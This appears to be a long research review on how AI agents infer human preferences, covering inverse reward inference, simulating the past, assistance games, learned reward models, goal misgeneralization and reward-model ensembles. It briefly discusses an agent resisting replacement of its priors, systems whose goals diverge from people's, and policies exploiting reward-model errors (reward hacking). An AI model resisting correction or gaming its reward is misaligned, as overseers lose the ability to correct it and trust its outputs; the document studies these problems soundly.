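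Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that such a gap exists and give several reasons, but they don't prove it. A full account of someone's biases has to include their exact sizes and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Any particular account therefore seems to contain information that the behavior doesn't. A very long search for a simple rule has also failed.

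### Disputing the conjecture, or adding assumptions

Critics reply that the intended pair could be complicated and still be the simplest explanation. If Alice's behavior comes from a wish to exercise and a weak will, the shortest program for her behavior may contain those two parts. The indifferent and greedy pairs would then be that program plus some extra instructions. Critics also worry that the same argument would count against using simplicity in physics. One could say that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that has ever happened. That theory also fits the data, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is a useless guide.

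But physicists mostly want predictions, and any of the five pairs is enough to predict Alice. An agent that is supposed to help her needs to separate what she wants from her mistakes. Her brain may not contain a reward that the rest of it serves, and then the shortest program for her behavior would not separate the two. This seems a stronger reason to doubt simplicity as a guide than the length of the intended pair.

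Adjusting the prior doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann get similar results when they count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs, but would still allow mixtures that use one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

Their own answer is to add what they call normative assumptions, which say something about what people want or what counts as rational and can't come from behavior alone. People must already share some of these, because they often agree about when somebody is being irrational. (A language model trained on their writing may well absorb many of them.)

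In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a strong hand and decides to call. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident play that he has the better cards. These two rewards are exact opposites. Seeing her reasoning could show which one she has, because she would estimate the odds from the cards if she wanted money and from Bob's manner if she wanted to flatter him. But the observer would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

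Methods for inferring rewards usually assume that people are rational apart from random noise, so they misread anyone who makes the same mistake every day. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested an alternative in which a neural network learns the demonstrator's planner. This could infer rewards better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network could only approximate planning, and the loss from that approximation was much larger than the gain. The paper recommends combining flexible learning with what is already known about human biases.

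Russell reportedly accepts that inferring human goals may be hard in the limit, but thinks cognitive science could keep pace with AI. The best available prior would then be good enough for the agents in use at the time, even if it would fail with unlimited data. This scenario is more plausible for a short period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. It also requires agents to let researchers replace their priors with newer ones. Arbital's argument implies that a sufficiently capable agent would resist this if it expected the new prior to lead to different conclusions.

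## Reading unstated preferences from the world: the unbroken vase

The agents described so far learn what people want from a written reward, from feedback or from watching someone act. A robot that starts work in a house can also learn from how it finds the house. If a fragile vase has stood for years in the middle of a busy room, the people who live there have probably been stepping around it, which suggests they don't want it broken.

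*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) turns this idea into an algorithm. In the paper's example, Alice sends her robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest route. The reward she specified gives vases no weight, so a robot that followed it literally would walk into the vase and break it. But Alice used the room before the robot arrived, so the state she left it in is evidence about what she wants.

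### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues call the algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in inverse reward design, and the robot already knows how its actions and Alice's change the world. It then works as follows:

1. Take a candidate set of weights θ and a state of the room T steps before the robot arrived.
2. Work out how Alice would have acted over those T steps if θ were her reward. The model treats her as noisily rational, so she nearly always takes an action that is much better than the rest and chooses almost at random between actions of similar value.
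3. Add up the probabilities of all the histories that end in s₀, the state the robot now sees. The total is the likelihood p(s₀ | θ).
4. Adjust θ to make this likelihood as high as possible, given a bell-curve prior over the weights.
5. Add Alice's written reward, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much it counts, and plan with the sum.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) explain in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* why an unbroken vase suggests that Alice wants it intact. If she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it at some point, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it.

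To put numbers on this, suppose the robot starts with a 20% chance that Alice wants the vase intact, a 70% chance that she is indifferent and a 10% chance that she wants it broken. Each time she crosses the room, the vase survives with probability 0.99, 0.7 or 0.1 respectively. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Crossings, vase still intact | Wants it intact | Indifferent | Wants it broken |
|---|---|---|---|
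| 0 | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 28% | 70% | 1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0% |

If the vase is instead in a corner that Alice never passes, the robot can rule out that she wants it broken, because she would have gone over and broken it. But the vase is equally likely to survive whether she cares about it or not, so the odds between those two hypotheses don't change, and the probability that she cares rises only to 22%.

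### Trains, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in small grid worlds against three other robots. One followed the written reward literally, and another received a penalty for any change to the room's features. The third used relative reachability, a method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

| Environment | Written reward only | Penalty for change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
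|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, reward mentions the train | Succeeds | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Succeeds |
| Batteries, reward omits the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

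The robot penalized for change broke the toy train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple world, the written reward was zero everywhere. RLSP inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice had put them there, so the robot went on picking apples. In the battery world, one of two batteries was missing and the train was still running, so RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run. It also inferred that she disliked batteries, which explains the missing battery almost as well as her wanting the train to run.

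RLSP failed on the distant vase for the reason in the calculation above. The vase's weight stayed near zero, so the robot walked over it. The failure disappeared when the robot didn't know where Alice had started and considered every possibility, because from some starting points her shortest route would have gone through the vase. A vaguer belief about the past therefore made the robot safer, but this was a little lucky, since Alice had never actually needed to avoid the vase.

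The robot's inferences also depend on T, the assumed length of the past. If T is too short, Alice has had time for only one or two actions, which fit many goals. If T is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but it infers that Alice doesn't care much about apples because she picked only two in 100 steps.

### From one state to a simulated cheetah

Adding up every possible history is feasible only in tiny worlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to simulate backward from the observed state, then compared these histories with a forward simulation of what Alice would do under the current estimate of her reward. If the vase stays whole in the backward histories but breaks in the forward ones, the method raises the reward for an intact vase. The algorithm could infer how a simulated cheetah came to be balancing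 on its front leg, and reproduce the skill, from a single snapshot that included the speed of each joint.

This still required a simulator and a compact set of features, which another network learned beforehand. Lindner and colleagues explain that a network free to learn any reward from one state might give 1 to that exact state and 0 to everything else. That reward fits the evidence perfectly but is useless anywhere else, much like the greedy reward that accounted for Alice's alarm clock.

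### Where the room has nothing to add

An untouched thing is informative about people's preferences only if they had a reason to touch it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people must have avoided it, so the robot should too. Untouched lava on a convenient shortcut would be just as informative, but lava at the far end of the garden would not, because people would have no reason to cross it whatever they thought of it.

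The robot also needs to know which features of the room came from people's actions. Vases gather dust unless someone cleans them, so a dusty vase is little evidence of Alice's wishes. A robot that didn't know about dust would conclude that she had gone to some trouble to put it there. And an untidy room may belong to someone who likes it that way or, as Lindner and colleagues point out, to someone too busy to clean.

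Some of the most important preferences leave no trace of effort. People want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there for them, so RLSP would not infer the preference. Marklund and colleagues count evolution as a separate reason why the existing world carries information about what people want. The air suits people because they evolved in it. A robot could use this, but it would need a different likelihood, based on what sort of creature could have come to live here. The robot would then favor leaving the air alone, though it couldn't infer which changes to the world would be improvements.

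Both kinds of evidence are scarcer for states that only new technology makes possible. People could not have brought about such a state, so its absence is equally likely whether they would love it or hate it. A robot that surveyed the world in 1900 would have found no antibiotics, but it would have been wrong to conclude that nobody wanted any. A large share of the options available to a highly capable agent may lead to states of this kind.

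### What people have written down

The text that language models learn from covers more situations than a room can show, because novels, laws and arguments over thought experiments include things nobody has ever done. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that large-scale training on text can produce moral concepts without explicit moral instruction, although mostly English training text can skew them toward Western values.

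Christiano has doubts about goal inference, but he thinks realistic uncertainty about what people want is very unlikely to lead an AI to kill everyone. It is pretty obvious that people mind being killed. If an agent gave a one-in-a-million chance that they don't mind, a plan that killed them would be worthwhile in expectation only if its gain in that case were about a million times its loss otherwise. Arbital's agent, which divided all its probability between paperclips and staples, evidently hadn't learned even this basic fact about people.

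This seems right, and it answers the crudest versions of the worry. It is less reassuring about wet cement or a power grid's safety thresholds, where the relevant preferences are less widely shared and people rarely write them down.

### Predicting judgments in new cases

Experiments can test how far a model's knowledge extends beyond familiar cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) confirmed an earlier finding that models' moral ratings match people's on a set of 30 scenarios. The match got worse when the researchers made small wording changes that altered the scenarios' meaning. For example, people rated campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners as much more moral than campaigning to release rightfully convicted ones, but the models largely rated the two the same.

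Models may have read the original scenarios, or similar ones, in training. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with human responses on new scenarios. Most of the evidence that models can predict people therefore comes from cases where memory might have helped, which are the wrong cases for judging a prior over unprecedented situations.

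*SimBench* (2025) measured how well models predict the spread of people's answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing that all answers are equally common and 100 is a perfect match. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0. Stronger models scored much higher than weaker ones, which suggests that newer models would do better.

In a prior, the spread matters as much as the most likely answer. The Moral Machine study asked people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models agree closely with people's overall preferences but exaggerate them, giving nearly the same answer every time where people are divided. Suppose 30% of designers would consider a certain kind of ground harmful to cross, and a model estimates 3%. In the lava bet, the robot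 crosses if p is below 0.2, so it would cross because of that error.

Prompts can also shift the estimate. The survey notes that models' moral judgments vary with the language of the question, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) says that researchers know little about how stable the full distributions are. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) recommends checking each model against human data for each hypothesis. That is good advice for surveys, but there may be no human data for a situation nobody has faced.

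### Letting a language model write the prior

Some researchers already use language models to supply reward priors for robots. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a language model wrote a reward function, the researchers froze it, and the robot learned a correction from people's preferences between behaviors. The language model's function was the best of three priors on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. On walking tasks, it did worse than a simple reward for keeping the torso upright. The model had picked the right quantities (forward speed, posture and height) but combined them in a way that rewarded not walking, so the correction first had to cancel part of the prior.

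It could do so because the training data contained walking. A similar mistake about lava would have stayed in the reward unless someone had compared behaviors that involved lava.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses the kind of language-model search described earlier to refine reward code until it accounts for expert demonstrations. When several programs fit equally well, the model's tendencies influence which one the search finds. The advantage is that a person can read the code. Alice might notice that it contains nothing about lava, which she could not tell from a neural network's weights.

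### An assistant that learns what to build

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of an assistant that starts with a prior over goals. Their assistant, the Minecraft one mentioned earlier, helps a person build a house but can't see the plan. It can't list every possible goal, so a neural network predicts which type of block belongs in each position from what has been built so far. The assistant also predicts what the person will do next, and a search algorithm uses both sets of predictions to choose its actions.

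With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built about 3%. In a study, 16 people rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. If the new assistant built the walls too high and the person broke a block, it would work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

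Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models of human behavior and found that assistants trained with near-optimal simulated builders did worst. They did not compare goal priors in the same way. The training and test houses came from the same collection, made by people who were free to build any house they liked, so the prior suited the test well. The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, and without a penalty against this, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%. This hints at how much the prior matters, although the margins of error overlap.

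A person who wanted a bridge would be a harder test. The network gives every block type some probability in every position, so it doesn't rule out a bridge, but it has only learned how people correct an assistant that is building a house.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chat assistants. Developers would collect descriptions of tasks people might want done, have one language model play the user, and have another judge the result. If both models tended to overlook the same kind of mistake, the judge would be unlikely to catch one that the simulated user had missed.

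*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that works repeatedly with a person who knows something about the situation that the assistant can only infer from her actions. The paper proves that its algorithms approach at least 63% of the value of the best joint strategy, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), and cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. This guarantee is adequate for recurring chores, but it doesn't help with a hazard that the assistant meets only once.

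### Knowing what people want without wanting it

This evidence improves an agent's predictions. In an assistance game, better predictions lead directly to better behavior because the agent's objective is to give people what they want. A trained language model may use its predictions only to anticipate people or to tell them what they want to hear.

Christiano worries mainly about AI systems whose goals differ from people's. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described systems that want paperclips while people want to flourish. The future is then a compromise between the two, and if the systems are much more competent than people, it may be nearly all paperclips. More evidence about what people want would not change these systems' goals.

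Experiments have found smaller gaps between models' statements and their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded models' moral explanations on a scale from developmental psychology and found that some models' justifications ranked much higher than the choices they were defending. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) found that in healthcare cases, models reliably simulated some stages of people's thinking but deviated systematically on the decisions with consequences. Neither result shows that a model has goals of its own, but both are reasons not to rely on a model's good answers about human values to predict what it will do.

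In unprecedented cases, people may also have no settled judgment for the agent to learn. Suppose a new treatment could erase a painful memory, and a model predicts that 60% of people would approve. If they have firm views and disagree, the agent can ask the person it works for. If hardly anyone has thought about it, her answer may depend on how the agent words the question, and she may change her mind after living with the result. Marklund and colleagues assume that a designer could spell out her preferences given enough time. In a case like this, she might have to form them first, and an agent that chose which examples to show her would help determine what they became.

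## Learned reward models: what the network assumes where training data stop

An assistant that learns from people's answers has to turn those answers into something it can maximize. Developers of language models usually do this with a reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. In the earlier cases somebody chose a prior, such as a bell curve around zero or a range from −10 to +10 for lava, even if they chose it carelessly. A neural network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It scores even responses unlike any in its training data, but nobody specifies a prior for them.

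### Learning a score from comparisons

To train a reward model, a developer first collects comparisons. Raters see a prompt x and two answers, and pick the better one. The developer then takes a language model that has already learned to predict text (this earlier stage is pretraining), adds a final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), and adjusts the parameters until the scores fit the raters' choices. The Bradley–Terry model connects scores to choices:

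P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the first answer scores 2 points higher, raters should choose it 88% of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, so here it is 0.13 if the rater picks the first answer and 2.13 if she picks the second. Developers use the finished reward model to train another language model by reinforcement learning, or to pick the highest-scoring of n sampled answers (best-of-n).

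Comparisons don't fully determine the reward, even for familiar answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions of which answer raters prefer. This is harmless as long as the scores are only used to rank answers to the same prompt. Comparisons also don't always show how much better one answer is than another. If every rater prefers A to B, a lead of 5 points gives a loss of 0.007 and a lead of 50 gives practically none, so the data put no upper limit on the gap. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues conclude in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) that the difference between the learned and the true reward can grow without bound even when training minimizes the loss perfectly.

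Answers unlike those in the data are a bigger problem. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 five times, changing only the random seed, and then turned each copy into a reward model five times. They did this at three sizes and for three tasks. On held-out summaries, the 25 reward models of the largest size matched the raters' choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

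Some of the disagreement between reward models is harmless, since the top two of 16 summaries may be almost equally good. However, models from other pretraining runs gave the winning summary a clearly lower score than the model that picked it did. The reward models' rankings became even less alike as reinforcement learning moved the outputs away from anything the raters had seen.

### Low error and high regret

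A developer normally checks a reward model on comparisons held back from training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study what a good result on such a test guarantees. They prove that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a policy with low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to have an error that low and still produce a policy with high regret. They find similar problems when training penalizes the policy for moving far from the original model.

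Suppose a reward model is exactly right except on one answer in 10,000, which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error is 0.001. Someone who samples ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will draw an overrated answer about once in 1,000 tries. With 100,000 samples they will almost certainly draw one, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning may learn to produce such answers every time. A lower average error would help here because the overrated answers occasionally appear in the data, unlike lava on Alice's maps.

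### The prior in an untrained network

Before training, a network with random parameters already computes some function. Drawing the parameters many times and counting how often each function comes up gives a probability for every function. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues treat these probabilities as a prior, P(f), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). If the training data contain no noise, Bayes' rule discards every function that gets a training example wrong and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The data therefore don't change the relative odds of the remaining functions, just as they didn't for the lava weight.

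Developers train networks with gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, rather than by drawing parameters at random until something fits. Gradient descent could have a bias of its own, so Mingard and colleagues tested whether it ends up with the same functions as the Bayesian calculation. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers to sort images of handwritten digits into odd and even. They trained it until it got all 10,000 training images right, then recorded its answers on 100 other images. There are about 10³⁰ possible sets of answers, and a network that size could produce any of them while still fitting the training images.

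They trained a million such networks from different random starts. A few tens of answer sets made up 90% of the probability, and the same sets dominated the Bayesian posterior. For these sets, the probability after training was typically within a factor of ten of the posterior probability. The likely functions made few errors and tended to be simple, in the sense that few images lay close to a point where the answer would flip. In a network for pictures of clothing, adding a layer that keeps only the strongest signal from each small patch made the most accurate function more probable, both in the posterior and after training.

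A network's design is therefore a prior in a fairly literal sense, and training takes something like a random draw from the posterior. The evidence comes from small networks that sorted items into two classes, with test sets of 50 to 100 items. The experiments approximated the posterior by treating the network as infinitely wide, and different training algorithms produced small but measurable differences. The main limit here is that the test images came from the same collections as the training images. The experiments therefore show how networks fill the gaps between training examples, but not how they treat something absent from those examples, such as lava.

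Reward models start from a pretrained language model, so whatever that model learned in pretraining is also part of the prior. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, found that the model's size and starting point affected performance most.

### Running right

A bias toward simple functions helps when the simple function is the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave an example where it isn't. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training the coin was always at the far right. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in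 a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The reward function correctly rewarded coins and nothing else. But "get the coin" and "run right" earned the same score on every training level, and running right was apparently easier to learn. The agent's score on the test levels can hide this. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%.

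One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments comes close to measuring the prior directly. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. Training had given no evidence about whether color or shape mattered. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, so it evidently had a strong bias toward color. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chooses actions learned a direction as its proxy, while the part that predicts reward learned a location from the same experience.

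A little more variety in training can change the outcome. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior, and more randomization helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. A little variety isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese near one corner of a maze, it kept relying on location until the cheese was placed across quite a large area.

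An ideal Bayesian reasoner would have needed only one level with a misplaced coin to rule out "run right" as the source of reward. Real training depends on how often such levels occur, because an agent that fails on 2% of levels already scores close to the maximum. This is another limit on the Bayesian picture, since Mingard and colleagues studied only networks that fitted every training example, which agents in complicated games rarely do.

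### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this observation in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a training level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1, and 1% of levels are distinguishing because the cheese is away from the corner. An agent that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99. If training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well produce this agent, which will then fail wherever the cheese is usually elsewhere.

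Their remedy is to train for the lowest regret on the worst possible mixture of levels. An adversary looking for such a mixture would choose only levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the corner-running agent would lose up to 1 on each. The proof that this works is short:

1. The agent can see which level it is in, so in principle it could play every level perfectly. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
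2. An agent within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels.
3. The levels it meets after deployment are one such mixture, as long as they belong to the set the adversary could choose from.

Minimax regret took the worst case over a range of possible rewards in the lava bet, but here it uses only one reward and takes the worst case over levels.

In practice the adversary is a program that stores the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short and trains the agent on them more often. A more flexible version also edits stored levels to make similar ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried both in three small maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, 1% was enough for every regret-based method, and some needed less.

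The flexible method did worse than ordinary training in the third game, in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. Estimating regret requires the best possible score on a level, and the program used the best score the agent had achieved there so far. On distinguishing levels, the agent rarely did well enough to reveal what it was missing. When the researchers supplied the exact best score, the method held up in all three games, even with one distinguishing level in 100,000. If there are none at all, it can succeed only if its edits can create some.

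The method also needs a reward that is reliable on the levels it finds, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Alice's reward isn't, because it has no penalty for lava. Driving through lava therefore causes no regret, so the presence of lava doesn't make the adversary more likely to pick a level. Regret-based training can correct a network's bias toward the wrong goal only when the reward already distinguishes the two goals.

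### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of what a language model learns in pretraining survives when developers turn it into a reward model. The study builds on exhaustive token search, in which a researcher gives a reward model a question that calls for a one-word answer and scores every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary as the reply. In earlier work, Christian and colleagues had asked for the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama gave them to "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

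The new study covered ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. To limit computation, the researchers scored only words from two psychological dictionaries instead of the whole vocabulary. One dictionary lists words for agency, meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and for communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "friends").

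When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. Cohen's d ranged from 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings followed bell curves, a gap that size would put the average of one group above about two-thirds of the other. The difference also appeared at the top of the rankings, which matters most for a model trained to maximize the score. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

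The results from the second dictionary were less consistent. On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On the negative questions, the difference clearly reversed only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity it stayed in the same direction, as though some words scored higher with one family whatever the question.

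These ten models differ in size as well as base. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion, so the comparison alone can't establish where the difference comes from. Christian and colleagues therefore took small Gemma and Llama language models that had never been reward models and recorded the probability each assigned to 82 nouns from the first dictionary as answers. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions.

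They also compared the two families word by word. If p is the probability one model gives to a word and q is the probability another gives it, log q − log p behaves like the reward that would turn the first model into the second. Rare tokens can have huge ratios that make no difference to what either model writes, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the average probability:

score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

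A word whose probability rises from 10% to 50% scores 0.48, while a fragment that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores only about 0.000003, despite its much larger ratio. In the comparison from Gemma to Llama, "Freedom" had the highest score of all 85,517 tokens, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

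### How much the comparisons changed

To see how preference training affects this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. Each pair of runs used identical data and training settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 of about 9,600 steps, and then stopped narrowing before it closed.

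In a second series, they used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another source. The source made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. They estimate that mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. They chart the remaining gaps but don't give the reduction as a percentage.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma one. Its preference did not weaken during training, and its gap with Llama remained after 106,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its biases too.

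Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They put "I am a woman." before one copy of an answer and "I am a man." or nothing before another, then checked which copy a reward model scored higher. They did the same with statements about race. One Llama-based reward model, trained on answers from a legal advice forum on Reddit, chose the "woman" copy over the plain one 98.8% of the time. Adding that sentence to the worse of two different answers lowered the model's accuracy by 18 percentage points.

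Before preference training, each base model had its own pattern of bias, which Kumar and colleagues call a fingerprint. Flan-T5-Large favored "white" over "hispanic", while Falcon-7B did the reverse. After training on Reddit data, all the models favored "woman" among the gender statements, and most favored "black" among the race statements. When the training data were machine-written answers collected by Anthropic, the reward models favored the copy with no statement. The direction of the bias changed with the data set, whatever the base model, so Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the data.

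Both findings can hold, because the base model's influence depends on how many comparisons bear on the question. Suppose two base models start at +1 and −1 on a question of value, each with a prior standard deviation of 1, and each relevant comparison acts like a measurement whose error also has a standard deviation of 1. After n relevant comparisons, the gap between the models is 2 / (1 + n). The gap is 0.02 after 99 relevant comparisons, but it is still 1 after only one, even if the data set contains 100,000 comparisons about other things. People on Reddit often say who they are, and readers' votes may well depend on it, whereas raters seldom have to say whether freedom is greater than love.

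The two studies also measured different things. Kumar and colleagues looked mainly at which statement wins, and models can agree on that while differing in how strongly they favor it. On the legal advice data, the winning gender statement won 86% of the time on average for the least biased of seven base models and 98% for the most biased, so some of the difference between base models probably remained in their results too.

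Kumar and colleagues reduced the bias by adding copies of the training comparisons with randomly chosen statements in front of the answers. This works much like the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, because it breaks the link between the statement and the better answer. Training on statements about race even made a model less sensitive to statements about gender, but someone first had to suspect that identity statements were a source of bias.

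### Ensembles as a stand-in for a posterior

If training a network is roughly like drawing a function from a posterior, training several should give several draws. Where the draws disagree, the data don't determine the reward. Ensembles, the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, use this idea. *RewardUQ* describes the usual method, which takes the members' average score as the estimate r and their standard deviation as the uncertainty u. The interval runs from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets how cautious to be. A system can then penalize answers with wide intervals or optimize the lower end, much as Alice's robot planned for the worst of its sampled lava weights.

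Training many large networks takes a lot of compute, so developers often keep one pretrained model frozen and train only small output layers, called heads, on top of it. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) puts ten heads on one frozen Gemma model, each with 2,048 trainable parameters. The heads gave noticeably different scores, by more than a constant offset could explain.

A simple head scores an answer by multiplying each of the 2,048 numbers in the frozen model's internal description by a weight of its own and adding up the results. If the frozen model describes two answers identically, each head must give them the same score, just as a robot that perceives lava as dirt must score it as dirt. If an answer differs from everything in training, gradient descent has never changed the weights that respond to the difference, so every head still has its random starting values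 there. The heads' disagreement then reflects how widely those starting values were spread, and halving the spread would halve the apparent uncertainty with no change in the data.

Reward models in an ensemble tend to share errors if they share pretraining. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, when one reward model picked an answer, others from the same pretraining run tended to overrate that answer too. An ensemble of five reward models from different pretraining runs was therefore more useful than five from one run. In best-of-n selection of summaries, with a larger reward model as judge, the ensemble from different runs beat the starting model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble from one run and 85.3% for the average single reward model.

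Even the better ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were formatted as lists, so the raters had given little reason to reward lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became short, with few numbers, when it was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the answers into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and source of text and differed only in their random seed.

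Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement gives no warning of this. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. With J members,

- variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

The shared part appears only in the first line. The table uses five members, each with a total error variance of 2:

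| Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.08 |

The ensemble looks most certain in the last row, where it is least accurate. Adding members doesn't help much. In the middle row, a hundred members would still have an error variance of 1.01, about the same as two fully independent members. Similarly, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score does as well as one trained on the average of all the reward models the same process could produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more exactly.

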